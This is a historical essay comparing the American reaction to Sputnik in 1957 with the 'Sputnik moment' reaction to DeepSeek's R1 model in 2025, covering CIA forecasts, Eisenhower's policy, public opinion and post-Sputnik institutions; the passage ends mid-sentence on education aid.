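# Technological surprise and reactions to it, from Sputnik to DeepSeek

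## What happened in October 1957 and in January 2025?

A technological surprise is an event showing that a rival can do something observers had thought was beyond it or further off. The standard example is the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Many Americans had assumed their country led the world in technology, and the launch set off a political crisis in the United States. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an artificial intelligence (AI) model that came close to matching a leading American model on several tests. Within a week, a well-known American investor called it "AI's Sputnik moment". The phrase "Sputnik moment" usually means a public demonstration of a rival's technology that people take as proof that they have fallen behind and as a call to catch up.

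### Two announced satellites

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had hidden its plans for a satellite. Both plans were part of the International Geophysical Year, a programme of coordinated research on the Earth, its atmosphere and its interactions with the Sun. It ran from 1 July 1957 to the end of 1958 and involved scientists from 67 nations, according to NASA's *65 Years Ago*. At a meeting in Rome in October 1954, the scientists behind the programme recommended launching small satellites during it. Soviet scientists attended the meeting, as President Dwight Eisenhower (1957) noted in *Statement by the President Summarizing Facts*.

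On 29 July 1955 Eisenhower's press secretary, James Hagerty, announced that the United States would launch satellites. On 2 August the Soviet academician Leonid Sedov told reporters in Copenhagen to expect a Soviet satellite "in the near future". NASA's *Korolev and Freedom of Space*, which draws on material that became available after the Soviet Union collapsed, traces what each side did next. They differed mainly in their choice of rocket.

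An American committee considered three satellite proposals. The Air Force wanted to use its Atlas missile, which was still in development, but the committee rejected this because it might have slowed work on the missile. The Army proposed launching a five-pound satellite with few instruments on its existing Redstone missile. The Naval Research Laboratory offered much better instruments on a new rocket, Vanguard, which had not yet been built. On 3 August 1955 the committee chose Vanguard, by some accounts so narrowly that one member's absence through illness may have decided the vote. The administration deliberately kept the satellite separate from the weapons programme. Eisenhower later conceded that merging the two "could have produced an orbiting United States satellite before now", but said it would have harmed both science and missile development. His advisers also had the unstated aim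 of using a harmless scientific satellite to establish that any country's satellites may pass over any other country, so that American reconnaissance satellites could follow.

Sergei Korolev, the leading Soviet rocket designer, proposed instead to launch his satellite on the R-7, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a warhead between continents. His bureau had been developing it since May 1954. At the end of August 1955 a government commission approved a satellite of one and a half tons, over the objections of missile specialists who feared for their own schedule. Work on the satellite fell behind. Korolev had also received a report that the Americans had tried and failed to launch a satellite in September 1956. They had actually tested a missile, but Korolev believed the report, and in January 1957 he proposed launching two much simpler satellites of about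 100 kilograms each in order to be first. Sputnik 1 was therefore partly a Soviet reaction to a mistaken belief about the United States.

After a string of failures, the R-7 flew successfully on 21 August 1957. A CIA document dates the Soviet announcement to 26 August, and Pravda printed it the next day. The state news agency TASS claimed "the possibility of rocket launches to any region of the globe" in its *Announcement of Soviet ICBM Test* (1957). According to RussianSpaceWeb's list of R-7 flights, the dummy warhead had broken up about 10 kilometres above the Kamchatka peninsula, which TASS did not mention. Many Americans doubted that the test had happened as described. In July, the CIA had told the Pentagon that a Soviet satellite might go up as early as September.

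### From Sputnik 1 to Explorer 1

Korolev moved the launch forward two days from 6 October because he feared that the Americans would launch during a conference on rockets and satellites then under way in Washington. The modified R-7 rocket lifted off at 10:26 p.m. Moscow time on Friday 4 October. Pravda's *Announcement of the First Satellite* (1957) described a sphere 58 centimetres across, weighing 83.6 kilograms, that circled the Earth every hour and thirty-five minutes and carried two radio transmitters whose signals were strong enough for amateurs to pick up.

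The satellite had crossed the United States twice before anyone there knew of it, according to NASA's *Sputnik Night*. News of the launch reached Washington that evening during a reception for the conference delegates at the Soviet embassy. Lloyd Berkner, the American geophysicist who had first suggested what became the Geophysical Year, called for quiet and congratulated his hosts.

On 3 November the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 2, which carried a dog, Laika. NASA's *Sputnik and the Dawn of the Space Age* gives its weight as 508.3 kilograms. Eisenhower had already reopened the Army's option on 8 October, when he asked his defence secretary to have the Army prepare a Jupiter-C, a rocket derived from the Redstone. The order did not reach the Army's rocket team or the public until 8 November.

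The first attempt used a Vanguard rocket, on 6 December. With the press watching, it rose about four feet, lost thrust, fell back onto its pad and exploded. Newspapers' names for it included "Flopnik" and "Kaputnik", according to NASA's *60 Years Ago*. The satellite on board, a test sphere six inches across, weighed three pounds, well under a hundredth of the weight of Sputnik 2. The first American satellite, Explorer 1, reached orbit on 31 January 1958, 119 days after Sputnik 1. A modified Jupiter-C launched it, as Eisenhower announced in *Statement by the President Announcing the Successful Launching Into Orbit*. That rocket was a close relative of the one the committee had passed over in 1955.

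### Why a satellite suggested a missile

In August 1957 the Soviet government claimed to have an intercontinental missile, and Americans could choose not to believe it. Sputnik made the claim much harder to doubt, because launching a satellite takes nearly the same rocket as sending a warhead to another continent.

A satellite is always falling, but it stays up because it moves forward so fast that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as quickly as it drops. Once a missile's engines stop, its warhead also coasts under gravity along the same kind of ellipse. The warhead moves a little more slowly, so part of its ellipse lies inside the Earth, and it lands where the ellipse meets the ground. The Space Review's *A space launch vehicle by any other name…* explains this geometry and concludes that a builder can in theory "de-tune" a satellite launcher into a ballistic missile by changing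 its guidance and the way it releases its load.

In 1946, eleven years before Sputnik, the Army Air Forces asked Project RAND, a new research group at the Douglas Aircraft Company, whether a satellite was feasible. *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship* (Griggs, Ridenour and colleagues, 1946) concluded that it was, and that there was "little difference in design and performance" between a satellite rocket and an intercontinental missile. According to its figures, reprinted in the historian R. Cargill Hall's *Origins of U.S. Space Policy*, a missile with a range of 6,000 miles needs a launch speed of 4.4 miles per second (about 7.1 kilometres), and a satellite needs 5.1 (about 8.2 kilometres). The missile therefore needs about 86 per cent of the satellite's speed and, because energy rises with the square of speed, only about three quarters as much energy for each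 kilogram it delivers.

A rocket can carry a heavier load across an ocean than it can put into orbit. In DW's *A shared history* (2017), the space historian David Baker estimates roughly that a rocket able to send a two-ton warhead to another continent might put one ton into orbit. People therefore paid close attention to the weight of the Sputniks, the first of which weighed 184 pounds. An American military official at a congress in Barcelona, whom NASA quotes from *Aviation Week*, said that if the satellite weighed 18 pounds the Russians were ahead, and "if it weighs 180 pounds, I'm scared!"

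The inference has limits, because a launch into orbit does not show that a warhead can survive the heat of re-entry, land near its target and explode at the right moment. A satellite does not have to survive re-entry, and Pravda told its readers that Sputnik would burn up in the atmosphere. The R-7's dummy warheads had already disintegrated during re-entry twice, the second time on 7 September, in the rocket's second successful flight. The Space Review concludes that the rocket worked but could not yet deliver a warhead to any target.

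Americans disagreed about what the launch proved about Soviet missiles. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said that the Russians now undoubtedly had "the ultimate weapon". NASA's *One Small Ball in the Air* treats his remark as typical of Congress. Eisenhower was more cautious in *The President's News Conference* of 9 October (Eisenhower, 1957). He agreed that the launch proved "a very powerful thrust" in Soviet rocketry and called that important, but said that without knowing a missile's accuracy, one knew nothing about its usefulness in war.

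### DeepSeek, from V3 to R1

R1 is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on huge amounts of text. Training takes a lot of compute (processing power), most of which comes from specialised chips. In early 2025 the American company Nvidia made the best of these chips. Running the finished model for users also takes compute.

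A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Developers give the model problems whose answers a computer can check, for example in mathematics or programming, and reinforce the lines of working that lead to a correct answer. The model learns to try a step, test it, and go back if it is wrong. This improves its results on hard problems, but each answer takes more compute. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

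OpenAI kept o1's weights private, so outsiders could use the model only through the company's service. R1 is an open-weight model. DeepSeek published its weights under a licence that lets anyone with suitable hardware run, test and alter the model. Journalists often called R1 "open-source", but DeepSeek did not release the training data, so nobody outside the company could reproduce the training exactly.

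Another way to pass on a model's abilities is distillation, in which a developer trains one AI model on the outputs of another. The model trained this way gains some of the other's abilities, usually with much less compute. DeepSeek released several smaller models trained on answers from its own R1 model. A company can also distil a competitor's model, with or without permission, by sending it large numbers of questions and collecting the replies.

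American policy towards China relied on limiting its access to computing power, and since October 2022 the US government had restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Under these chip export controls, Nvidia could ship only a weaker version of its products there, according to Christiaan Hetzner's *Fortune* article *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'* (2025). *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described the conventional wisdom of the time that the United States had a decisive lead in language models, partly because its companies could afford huge quantities of Nvidia's best chips.

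DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024. V3 was a conventional language model with open weights and no extra reasoning training. It got far more notice from specialists than from the public. R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, followed on 20 January 2025. Around the same time, three other Chinese laboratories announced models that they said could match o1. CSIS thought it likely that the Chinese government had orchestrated the timing, but offered no evidence.

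The general alarm came several days later. In the week of R1's release, the new Trump administration unveiled Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure based on the premise that leadership in AI takes vast spending. Meanwhile, DeepSeek's free app climbed to the top of Apple's download chart. On Sunday 26 January, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted, "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment." On Monday 27 January, a week after R1's release and a month after V3's, Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent. Other technology shares also fell, as investors worried that AI companies might need fewer expensive chips than expected.

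### Misjudgement and overreaction

People who call an event a Sputnik moment tend to claim both that their own side underestimated the rival and that a large response is now warranted. These claims need separate evidence.

Whether people misjudged the rival depends on what they believed before the event. The evidence for that is in earlier forecasts, intelligence estimates and published test results. Shock on the day is weak evidence, since the public can be surprised by something that specialists had expected for months.

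An account of either surprise should specify who was surprised. In 1957 the Americans concerned included a president, intelligence analysts, rocket engineers, senators and newspaper readers, who had access to very different information. In 2025 they included AI researchers, the officials responsible for export controls, and shareholders. One group may have judged the rival's abilities about right while another was badly wrong, and the group that was wrong may have been the one that decided what to do next.

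Here, an overreaction means a measure that a government, company or investor would not have chosen had they known the rival's true capability. Because this standard relies on hindsight, someone who acts sensibly on bad information can still overreact. The definition also does not depend on whether the measure did any good. A scholarship programme that passes only because legislators believe in a nonexistent threat is an overreaction even if the scholarships turn out to be money well spent. A wasteful project is not an overreaction if officials would have started it anyway.

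## Who was surprised by Sputnik, and why did it become a crisis?

Eisenhower had ample warning of Sputnik. CIA officials had said since 1954 that launching a satellite was feasible, and by early 1957 the president knew that the Soviets might launch one that year. Most members of Congress, journalists and voters knew none of this. The CIA and others had also warned the administration that coming second would damage American prestige, but it largely disregarded that warning.

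### The CIA's forecasts, 1954 to 1957

On 24 September 1954 Richard Bissell, a special assistant to the CIA's director, told the agency's deputy director, General Charles Cabell, in a memo that launching a small satellite within three years was "almost certainly feasible". He thought the Soviet Union and the United States were about equally capable of it. Sputnik went up three years and ten days later. Bissell wanted the United States to launch first for the sake of prestige. He also wrote that a Soviet capability that Washington had neither anticipated nor countered would seriously threaten national security.

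In December 1955, the US intelligence agencies issued a formal forecast in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), their agreed written judgement. They believed that the Soviet Union was developing a satellite as fast as it could and might have a simple one, with few instruments, by 1958. In January 1956, the CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence told the Pentagon that a launch was possible even earlier, in late 1956 or early 1957, if Soviet leaders cared enough about being first and spared no expense. That was too early, since the R-7 did not fly successfully until August 1957.

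The CIA received mixed evidence about Soviet satellite plans in 1956. In April it heard that Leonid Sedov, who had promised in Copenhagen the year before that the Soviet Union would launch a satellite, now thought it might not be ready during the Geophysical Year. Analysts could not tell whether he was admitting to difficulties or trying to slow the Americans down. By August they had a report of a Soviet plan for 12 to 14 satellites, about twice the American number. They also inferred from a Soviet delegate's remark about American radar that the satellite would probably launch from Kapustin Yar, the older Soviet missile range, but it launched from a newer one, Tyuratam.

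In October 1956 Herbert Scoville, who ran the scientific office, forecast that the Soviet Union would make "a major effort to be the first country to orbit an earth satellite". The National Intelligence Estimate of March 1957 repeated his conclusions almost word for word and said that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite that year.

In April the CIA obtained new information that the Soviet Union was preparing for a launch. A satellite and an intercontinental missile would use much the same rocket, so analysts could not tell which to expect, and said so. On 10 May the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, briefed Eisenhower on missile activity at Tyuratam, using evidence from the U-2, a secret high-altitude spy plane.

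That summer a Soviet scientist told the Soviet press that the launch would come "in the next few months". On 27 June the CIA's weekly summary ran an article titled "Soviet Preparations for Early Launching of an Earth Satellite", but the article cautioned that official Soviet announcements at a recent conference had revealed nothing new. In an introduction to its released documents, the CIA now says that its scientific office reported in June that a launch was imminent, which is a stronger claim than the article's wording.

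On 5 July Dulles wrote to Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defence, that the evidence was too thin to say how probable any launch date was. He mentioned 17 September, the centenary of the birth of a founder of Soviet rocketry, as a possible date, but gave reasons to doubt it. A CIA report of 17 July quoted a Soviet scientist as saying "we will launch it this September or October". On 30 September the agency circulated a report from the rocket and satellite conference in Washington, where a Soviet scientist had said that the satellite was still being tested. Readers would have thought that the launch was some way off. Sputnik went up four days later, on the last day of the conference.

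### Strategic and tactical warning

Strategic warning means knowing that a rival can, or probably will, do something within some period, while tactical warning means knowing when and where. Eisenhower had strategic warning of Sputnik by March 1957 at the latest, but he never had tactical warning. Shortly before the launch, the CIA picked up signs that the Soviet Union was about to launch something, but could not link them to a satellite, and Dulles did not report them to the president until 5 October.

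When the CIA reviewed its estimates in May 1958, it also distinguished between predicting that the Soviets could launch a satellite and predicting that they would. The reviewers recalled that the agency had been "very proud of ourselves" when Sputnik bore out the estimate for 1957, then conceded, "Yet we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite." The agency had estimated only that the Soviets could launch one in 1957, which would have been equally correct if they had waited until 1959.

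The admission is perhaps too modest, because the March estimate also forecast a major effort to be first, which is a judgement about intentions. But an internal post-mortem found that the estimate rested "more on educated guesses than on hard facts". Scoville told a class of CIA trainees in 1961 that the agency had "guessed right, but still did not succeed", because it had too few facts to persuade anyone to act.

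Eloise Page, who worked in the unit that collected scientific intelligence, remembered things differently. In an interview years later, she said that by May 1957 her unit knew the launch would fall between 20 September and 4 October. According to Page, Colonel Jack White, who headed the scientific office's missile division, refused to circulate this because it came from the Soviets and he did not believe them. She bet him a case of champagne that the launch would happen, and won. The earliest released report with similar dates is the one from July, so she may have remembered the warning as earlier or more precise than it was. If she was right, the CIA had something close to tactical warning and did not pass it on, which would be a different intelligence failure from the one the newspapers alleged.

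Most of this record comes from the CIA's files, and the agency's own historians have done much of the work on it. They call Sputnik an intelligence success, but they write for the organisation that the press blamed in 1957. Outside writers largely agree with them. The Space Review's *The spooks and the Sputniks* concludes that the launch was no strategic surprise to the CIA. *The Real Sputnik Story* (2007), an article that draws on the historian Walter McDougall, calls the idea that Sputnik took America by surprise its "chief myth", though it accepts that the launch shocked the public.

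The size of the satellite and the power of its rocket did surprise officials. In October 1956 Scoville had forecast only a "small vehicle". According to *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter of *Eisenhower for Our Time*, Quarles told the National Security Council, the president's forum for defence and foreign policy, on 10 October 1957 that Soviet rocketry was better than the United States had believed. The CIA had therefore predicted the launch and its rough date, but much less of what the launch revealed about Soviet missiles, which was the part that mattered for defence.

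Few legislators had heard any of the forecasts. In 1956 and 1957 the CIA gave two congressional committees eight briefings on Soviet missiles, but its records of those briefings do not mention the satellite estimate. It told a few senior members about the estimate separately. Senator Russell, who said after the launch that the Russians had "the ultimate weapon", seems to have been one of them. He told a journalist that month that the CIA had kept senior members completely informed. Representative William Minshall of Ohio, who accused the agency of being "asleep at the switch", had almost certainly not been told.

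### Why Eisenhower accepted the risk of coming second

Eisenhower could have beaten the Soviet launch without knowing its date, because he had a rocket available that could have reached orbit sooner than Vanguard. On 20 September 1956 the Army's Jupiter-C had climbed to 682 miles and come down 3,350 miles from its launch pad, both records. Wernher von Braun, who led the Army's rocket team, had been warned not to put a satellite in the nose cone, so it held sand instead, according to American Heritage (1997). This was apparently the flight that Korolev mistook for a failed satellite launch. On 8 October 1957 Quarles told Eisenhower that there was no doubt the Redstone rocket could have orbited a satellite "a year or more ago".

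The Army's team put Explorer 1 into orbit 84 days after the order finally came on 8 November 1957. At that pace, an order in early July would have produced an American satellite at about the time of Sputnik. Lehman (2016) points out in *"Sputnik-like" Events* that the Army could move so quickly only because it had decided on its own to keep its launch options open. Still, the strategic warning of March 1957 came early enough to act on.

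The reasons for choosing Vanguard in 1955 (better instruments, no delay to the missiles, a precedent for overflight) still held, and none required it to be first. A Soviet satellite would set the overflight precedent just as well as an American one, and Lehman notes that Eisenhower hoped Sputnik would lead Moscow to accept reconnaissance satellites over Soviet territory. Because Vanguard was unclassified, scientists everywhere could also share its results without seeing military secrets.

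Eisenhower discounted the loss of prestige. The satellite policy he approved in May 1955 stated that "considerable prestige and psychological benefits" would go to the nation that launched first. That same month Nelson Rockefeller, then one of his special assistants, called it "a race that we cannot afford to lose". In April 1956 Scoville warned of serious damage to the country's scientific reputation if the Soviet Union succeeded first.

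None of this moved Eisenhower much. When the National Security Council discussed Vanguard's rising cost in May 1956, he said he had "not been notably enthusiastic" about the satellite programme to begin with, but that the country could not back out now. He put off a decision on six more satellites. Karl Weber, who wrote an internal history of the CIA's scientific office in 1972, complained that the administration had looked for "the most valuable research tool for the least money" and ignored the politics.

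Scoville thought harder facts might have led policymakers to act differently. That seems doubtful in Eisenhower's case. He already accepted that the Soviet Union might launch a satellite first, and a firmer date would not have changed his view that it mattered little.

### From forecast to crisis

Strategic warning would also have been enough to prepare the public. Lehman argues that the government instead announced its own satellite with great confidence and never suggested that the Soviet Union might launch one first, although the CIA had raised that possibility in writing. Americans therefore compared Sputnik with what their own government had promised.

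The administration then played the launch down. In its first statement, on 5 October, it called the satellite "of great scientific interest". When reporters asked whether that meant it had no significance for defence, press secretary James Hagerty said he was sticking with "scientific interest". The alarm took several days to build, according to NASA's *Dwight D Eisenhower and a Nose Cone*, and during that time Secretary of State John Foster Dulles supplied the arguments that became the official line. One was that the satellite's value to mankind would be "highly problematical" for a long time.

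Some of Eisenhower's officials were more dismissive. Sherman Adams, his chief of staff, said the country had no interest in "an outer-space basketball game". Percival Brundage, the budget director, predicted that people would forget the satellite within six months. Perle Mesta, a former American minister to Luxembourg, replied that "in six months we may all be dead". Wilkinson quotes this exchange from the trade magazine *Aviation Week* in *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space*. Lehman thinks such remarks sounded like sour grapes, coming from a government that had not managed to launch a satellite itself. In his view, assurances that American nuclear forces could cope with any Soviet advance only led people to ask whether the government knew what it was doing.

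Eisenhower faced 245 reporters on 9 October. He had told Detlev Bronk, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, that he wanted to calm people without belittling the Soviet achievement. The first reporter cited the satellite and the Soviet claim to have an intercontinental missile, and asked, "what are we going to do about it?" Eisenhower replied with a history of the Vanguard programme. He later said, famously, that the satellite itself "does not raise my apprehensions, not one iota". But he also said that its weight had astonished scientists, that the Soviets had probably gained a political advantage, and that he wished the United States were further ahead with missiles. *Sputnik and the Race for Space* suggests that he would have been more convincing if he had opened with his lack of concern and kept to it.

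When Eisenhower said that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota," he was referring to the satellite. Like his questioners, he was chiefly worried about the rocket. His staff secretary, General Andrew Goodpaster, recalled that Eisenhower had been thinking about Soviet long-range missiles for three or four years, and that Sputnik mattered to him for what it revealed about them.

Eisenhower was fairly calm, but he could not easily explain why because part of the reason was secret. American Heritage reports that U-2 photographs had shown no preparations for a Soviet first strike and suggested that the Soviet Union was behind in intercontinental missiles. In November Allen Dulles advised him to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites. Eisenhower refused because the flights violated Soviet airspace and admitting to them could have wrecked his attempts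 to reach agreements on Berlin and nuclear testing. He also feared that proof of American superiority would push the Soviet Union to arm faster. Soviet leaders already knew about the flights, so his silence mainly kept Americans uninformed.

A CSIS commentary argues that if the public had known what Eisenhower knew, critics would have found it far harder to claim that the country was behind. This is probably right about the mood of October 1957, but the photographs might not have ended the argument. The CIA's coverage of Soviet missile sites was incomplete, and in late August the agency had told a congressional subcommittee that it could neither confirm nor deny the Soviet missile test.

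Secrecy about American missiles added to the suspicion. On 21 October *Aviation Week* revealed that American radar stations in Turkey had been tracking Soviet missile launches for two years. The magazine's editor, Robert Hotz, complained that the stations were a secret only to the American people. According to Wilkinson, other newspapers took up the story and accused the administration of cutting its own missile work despite what it knew. Clifford Furnas, a former assistant secretary of defence, later told a House subcommittee that people would have had more confidence in the American programme if they had known more about it. Within weeks of the launch the Pentagon began releasing some test results and promised to let reporters watch a satellite launch.

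Eisenhower's opponents had no reason to help him calm the country. Senator Stuart Symington of Missouri, a possible Democratic candidate for president in 1960, called the satellite "more proof of growing Communist superiority in the all-important missile field". He blamed budget cuts and demanded a special session of Congress. Symington had been saying for years that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead, and Sputnik appeared to prove him right. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, mocked the promise that America's satellite would be better than the Soviet one: "Perhaps it will even have chrome trim and automatic windshield wipers." In January 1958 he told Democratic senators that whoever won the race for space would have "total control over the earth".

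Republicans were not united behind the president either. Vice President Richard Nixon thought Adams's basketball remark was disastrous, and warned an audience in San Francisco against dismissing Sputnik as a stunt. History News Network's *Ike's Wise Restrained Response to Sputnik* (2007) reports that politicians of both parties demanded dramatic action. The armed services had their own interests. Von Braun happened to be with the incoming defence secretary, Neil McElroy, on the evening of the launch, and begged him for permission to put up a satellite in sixty days. The Army and the Air Force each later argued that it should run the country's space programme.

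The administration then raised expectations again. Vanguard's original schedule called for about a dozen test flights, with no serious attempt at orbit before the seventh. After Sputnik 2, officials told reporters that an American satellite was about to go up, and an engineering test became, in *Newsweek*'s words, "the U.S. answer to the Soviet challenge". The rocket exploded on 6 December in front of television cameras. A Soviet delegate to the United Nations asked an American colleague whether the United States would like to apply for technical aid to backward nations. Lehman writes that the press, which had described the United States as moving to regain the lead, now described it as falling further behind. Eight of the eleven Vanguard launches up to September 1959 failed.

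### Did Americans panic?

The historians Kim McQuaid and Yanek Mieczkowski have argued that later accounts exaggerate the public's panic. *Sputnik and the Race for Space* quotes Mieczkowski's view that "the vast majority of Americans did not panic" and that "elite voices", mainly politicians and journalists, created the crisis. He accepts that some of them were sincerely afraid, but says others saw that President Eisenhower was vulnerable, and that the defence industry and scientists saw a chance to get more government money. The chapter itself, however, describes the public reaction as a panic. It also quotes an older judgement by the historian Robert Divine, who approved of Eisenhower's restraint but thought he had failed a crucial test of leadership by not convincing the public that all was well.

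Polls from soon after the launch mostly support Mieczkowski. *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958) records several that the social psychologist Donald Michael presented at a meeting in October 1958. Gallup found that Sputnik had surprised only about half of those it asked. In a Gallup sample from Washington and Chicago, 50 per cent thought it a blow to American prestige, and 60 per cent expected the United States to make the next great advance. In Minnesota, a *Minneapolis Star and Tribune* poll found that 65 per cent believed the country could launch its own satellite within 30 days. The Opinion Research Corporation found that 13 per cent thought the country had fallen dangerously behind, 36 per cent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 per cent considered it at least level with the Soviet Union.

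Michael's figures come without sample sizes, and some are from a single state or a pair of cities. Calm answers may also reflect a poor grasp of the subject. In Baltimore, a survey by Sidney Hollander Associates found that 60 per cent of people had heard of earth satellites but only about 17 per cent had a realistic idea of what they were, and Michael reported that these shares changed little after the launch. People who did not know that a rocket that launches satellites is nearly a missile had less reason to worry. The first American satellite went up 119 days after Sputnik, not within the 30 days that some Minnesotans had expected.

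National surveys by the University of Michigan suggest, however, that news of Sputnik reached almost everyone, even if few people came to understand it. The share of adults who knew nothing of satellites fell from 54 per cent before the launch to below 10 per cent within a month of it. The Survey Research Center's *Survey of Consumer Attitudes and Behavior, Spring 1958* (1992) covered 1,547 adults in homes sampled from 66 areas across the country. It repeated about a quarter of the *News Media Study, 1957*, which the university had carried out before Sputnik.

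Other polls show more fear. American Heritage cites a Gallup finding that half of Americans believed the Soviet Union led in missiles and long-distance rockets. By early 1958 more than a third thought Soviet missiles could wipe out most American cities within hours, and one in three expected a world war by the early 1960s. These answers suggest that the public had not shrugged Sputnik off. But American Heritage gives no comparable figures from before the launch, so the polls do not show how much of the fear was new. Eisenhower's approval rating also fell, from almost 80 per cent in late 1956 to about 50 per cent a year later, but during that year he also sent troops to enforce school integration in Little Rock and the economy went into recession.

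Letters to the editor do not settle how the public felt about Sputnik, since mostly people with strong feelings tend to write them. Wilkinson found one *New York Times* reader who thought Sputnik more dangerous than Pearl Harbor, and an *Aviation Week* reader who feared that satellites would beam down rays to disable American nuclear weapons. Other letter writers called for disarmament or defended the president.

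Timing may explain much of the disagreement. The most relaxed poll answers seem to date from the first weeks after the launch, while the most fearful ones reported in American Heritage date from early 1958. In the months between, the Soviets launched Sputnik 2, a Vanguard rocket exploded, a report on America's vulnerability to missiles leaked, and the speeches and headlines continued. Mieczkowski's argument is strong for October 1957 but weaker for the following winter. Even the fearful answers that winter were responses to pollsters' questions about danger, and they don't amount to mass panic.

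The impression of panic still had effects abroad. On 17 October the United States Information Agency, which tracked foreign opinion for the government, reported that American near-hysteria was making friendly countries more anxious, according to a NASA summary. The Globalist reports that a Gallup survey found American prestige had fallen in six of seven foreign cities.

Michael concluded that if Sputnik had caused any trauma, "it occurred in Washington and not among the general public". The morning after the launch, the *New York Times* announced it in a three-row headline, while the *Milwaukee Sentinel* ran a short article on page three. Michael thought most Americans were closer to the Milwaukee paper's view. But officials and politicians judged the public mood by the amount of news coverage and what commentators said, so they believed voters were much more alarmed than they were.

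## What did the United States do after Sputnik, and how much of it did Sputnik cause?

In the year after Sputnik, the US government moved its scientific advisers into the White House, set up two new agencies, one for research and one for space, sped up development of a missile submarine, gave the National Science Foundation far more money and passed a large education act. Officials, scientists or legislators had wanted most of these measures, or similar ones, before October 1957. Sputnik mainly affected when they happened, how large they were and what form they took. The largest expense that people associate with Sputnik, sending astronauts to the Moon, followed a separate decision in 1961.

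### Science advisers, ARPA and Polaris

Before Sputnik, a committee of scientists advised the Office of Defense Mobilization, which planned how to run the economy in a war. On 21 November 1957, eighteen days after Sputnik 2, Eisenhower moved the committee to the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee, according to Lehman. He also created the post of presidential science adviser and gave it to James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. NASA's *Legislative Origins of the National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* (1998), a collection of participants' memories, attributes the new post to Sputnik, which convinced Eisenhower that he needed to hear from scientists directly. The move required very little, since the committee already existed, but it soon affected policy. In March 1958 Killian recommended building a civilian space agency from an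 existing agency, and Eisenhower proposed it to Congress the next month.

The Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) in February 1958, at first mainly to run military space projects. The armed services had already begun some of this work, and ARPA soon passed many of its space projects to NASA. Lehman credits the agency with speeding up military and eventually civilian innovation. But its best-known achievement, the computer network that the internet grew from, dates from the late 1960s. Sputnik is the reason the agency existed by then, but it had much less influence on what the staff chose to work on.

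The Navy was already developing Polaris, a missile that submarines could fire from underwater. Around New Year 1958, after the first Vanguard rocket had exploded and the leaked Gaither report had added to fears about Soviet missiles, the Pentagon decided to speed up the program. Engineers cut a partly built attack submarine in two and inserted a section with sixteen missile tubes. The first patrol began in 1960. Lehman estimates that a new submarine design would have taken until 1965.

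The largest gain in time that anyone claims for these measures is five years, and Sputnik was only part of the reason for it. The shortcut also needed a smaller warhead, which the Livermore weapons laboratory had developed. Livermore also published Lehman's chapter, so he had some reason to emphasize the laboratory's role. The five-year estimate is also correct only if nobody would have thought of cutting up a submarine without the alarm over Sputnik.

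### NASA

Roger Launius, then NASA's chief historian, writes in the foreword to NASA's monograph that the parts of a space programme existed before Sputnik, and that the crisis led Congress to combine them. The main part was the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a research agency founded in 1915, which had about 8,000 employees, three large laboratories and an annual budget of roughly $100 million. On 14 January 1958 its director, Hugh Dryden, proposed that a civilian agency lead space research, and offered NACA for the job.

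The political push came from the Senate. George Reedy, an adviser to Lyndon Johnson, recalled in 1992 that he had let the subject "vegetate" for about two weeks after the launch. Then Charles Brewton, a former aide to Senator Lister Hill of Alabama, drove him into the Texas hills and told him that space as an issue could "clobber the Republicans", lead to tremendous advances and make Johnson president. Reedy sent Johnson a long memo on 17 October. Johnson was preoccupied with other problems and reluctant at first, but Senator Russell let him revive a dormant subcommittee, which held hearings from November to January.

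Reedy counted the Space Act among only three or four major laws of the century that Congress, not the president, had initiated. He also thought Eisenhower wanted the military to keep as much control as possible. But Reedy had worked for Johnson and was speaking 34 years later. His claim about Eisenhower also fits badly with the bill Eisenhower sent to Congress in April 1958, which put space activities under civilian control except where they concerned weapons and defence. Eisenhower signed the final act on 29 July, and NASA opened on 1 October, absorbing all of NACA.

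The direct response to Sputnik was only a small part of the growth in NASA's budget. *Moonshot*, a draft economic study of the space race (Kantor and Whalley, 2023), puts the agency's spending at $744 million in 1961 and $5.9 billion in 1966, when it took 4.4 per cent of the federal budget. The direct response was the rise from $100 million, under NASA's predecessor NACA, to $744 million, and some of that increase paid for teams and projects that NASA took over from the armed services. Nearly nine tenths of the total increase came after 1961. In April of that year Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth, and on 25 May President John F. Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon before the decade was out.

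Eisenhower had made no such commitment. Kantor and Whalley quote McDougall's judgement that Eisenhower wanted the United States to be a leader in space, but not necessarily the leader. Sputnik began the race and led to the agency that Kennedy used, but it was Kennedy who decided to spend the money, in reaction to a later Soviet flight.

### Education aid before Sputnik

The best-documented case is the National Defense Education Act of 1958. *The impact of Sputnik on education* (Physics Today, 2007) notes that school reform had been under discussion for most of a decade. The postwar baby boom had filled the schools, teachers were badly paid, and the main education lobbies wanted federal money for buildings and salaries. The Senate had passed aid bills in each of the last three Congresses, but all of them had died in the House, according to the U.S. Senate's *Sputnik Spurs Passage of the National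 Defense Education Act*.

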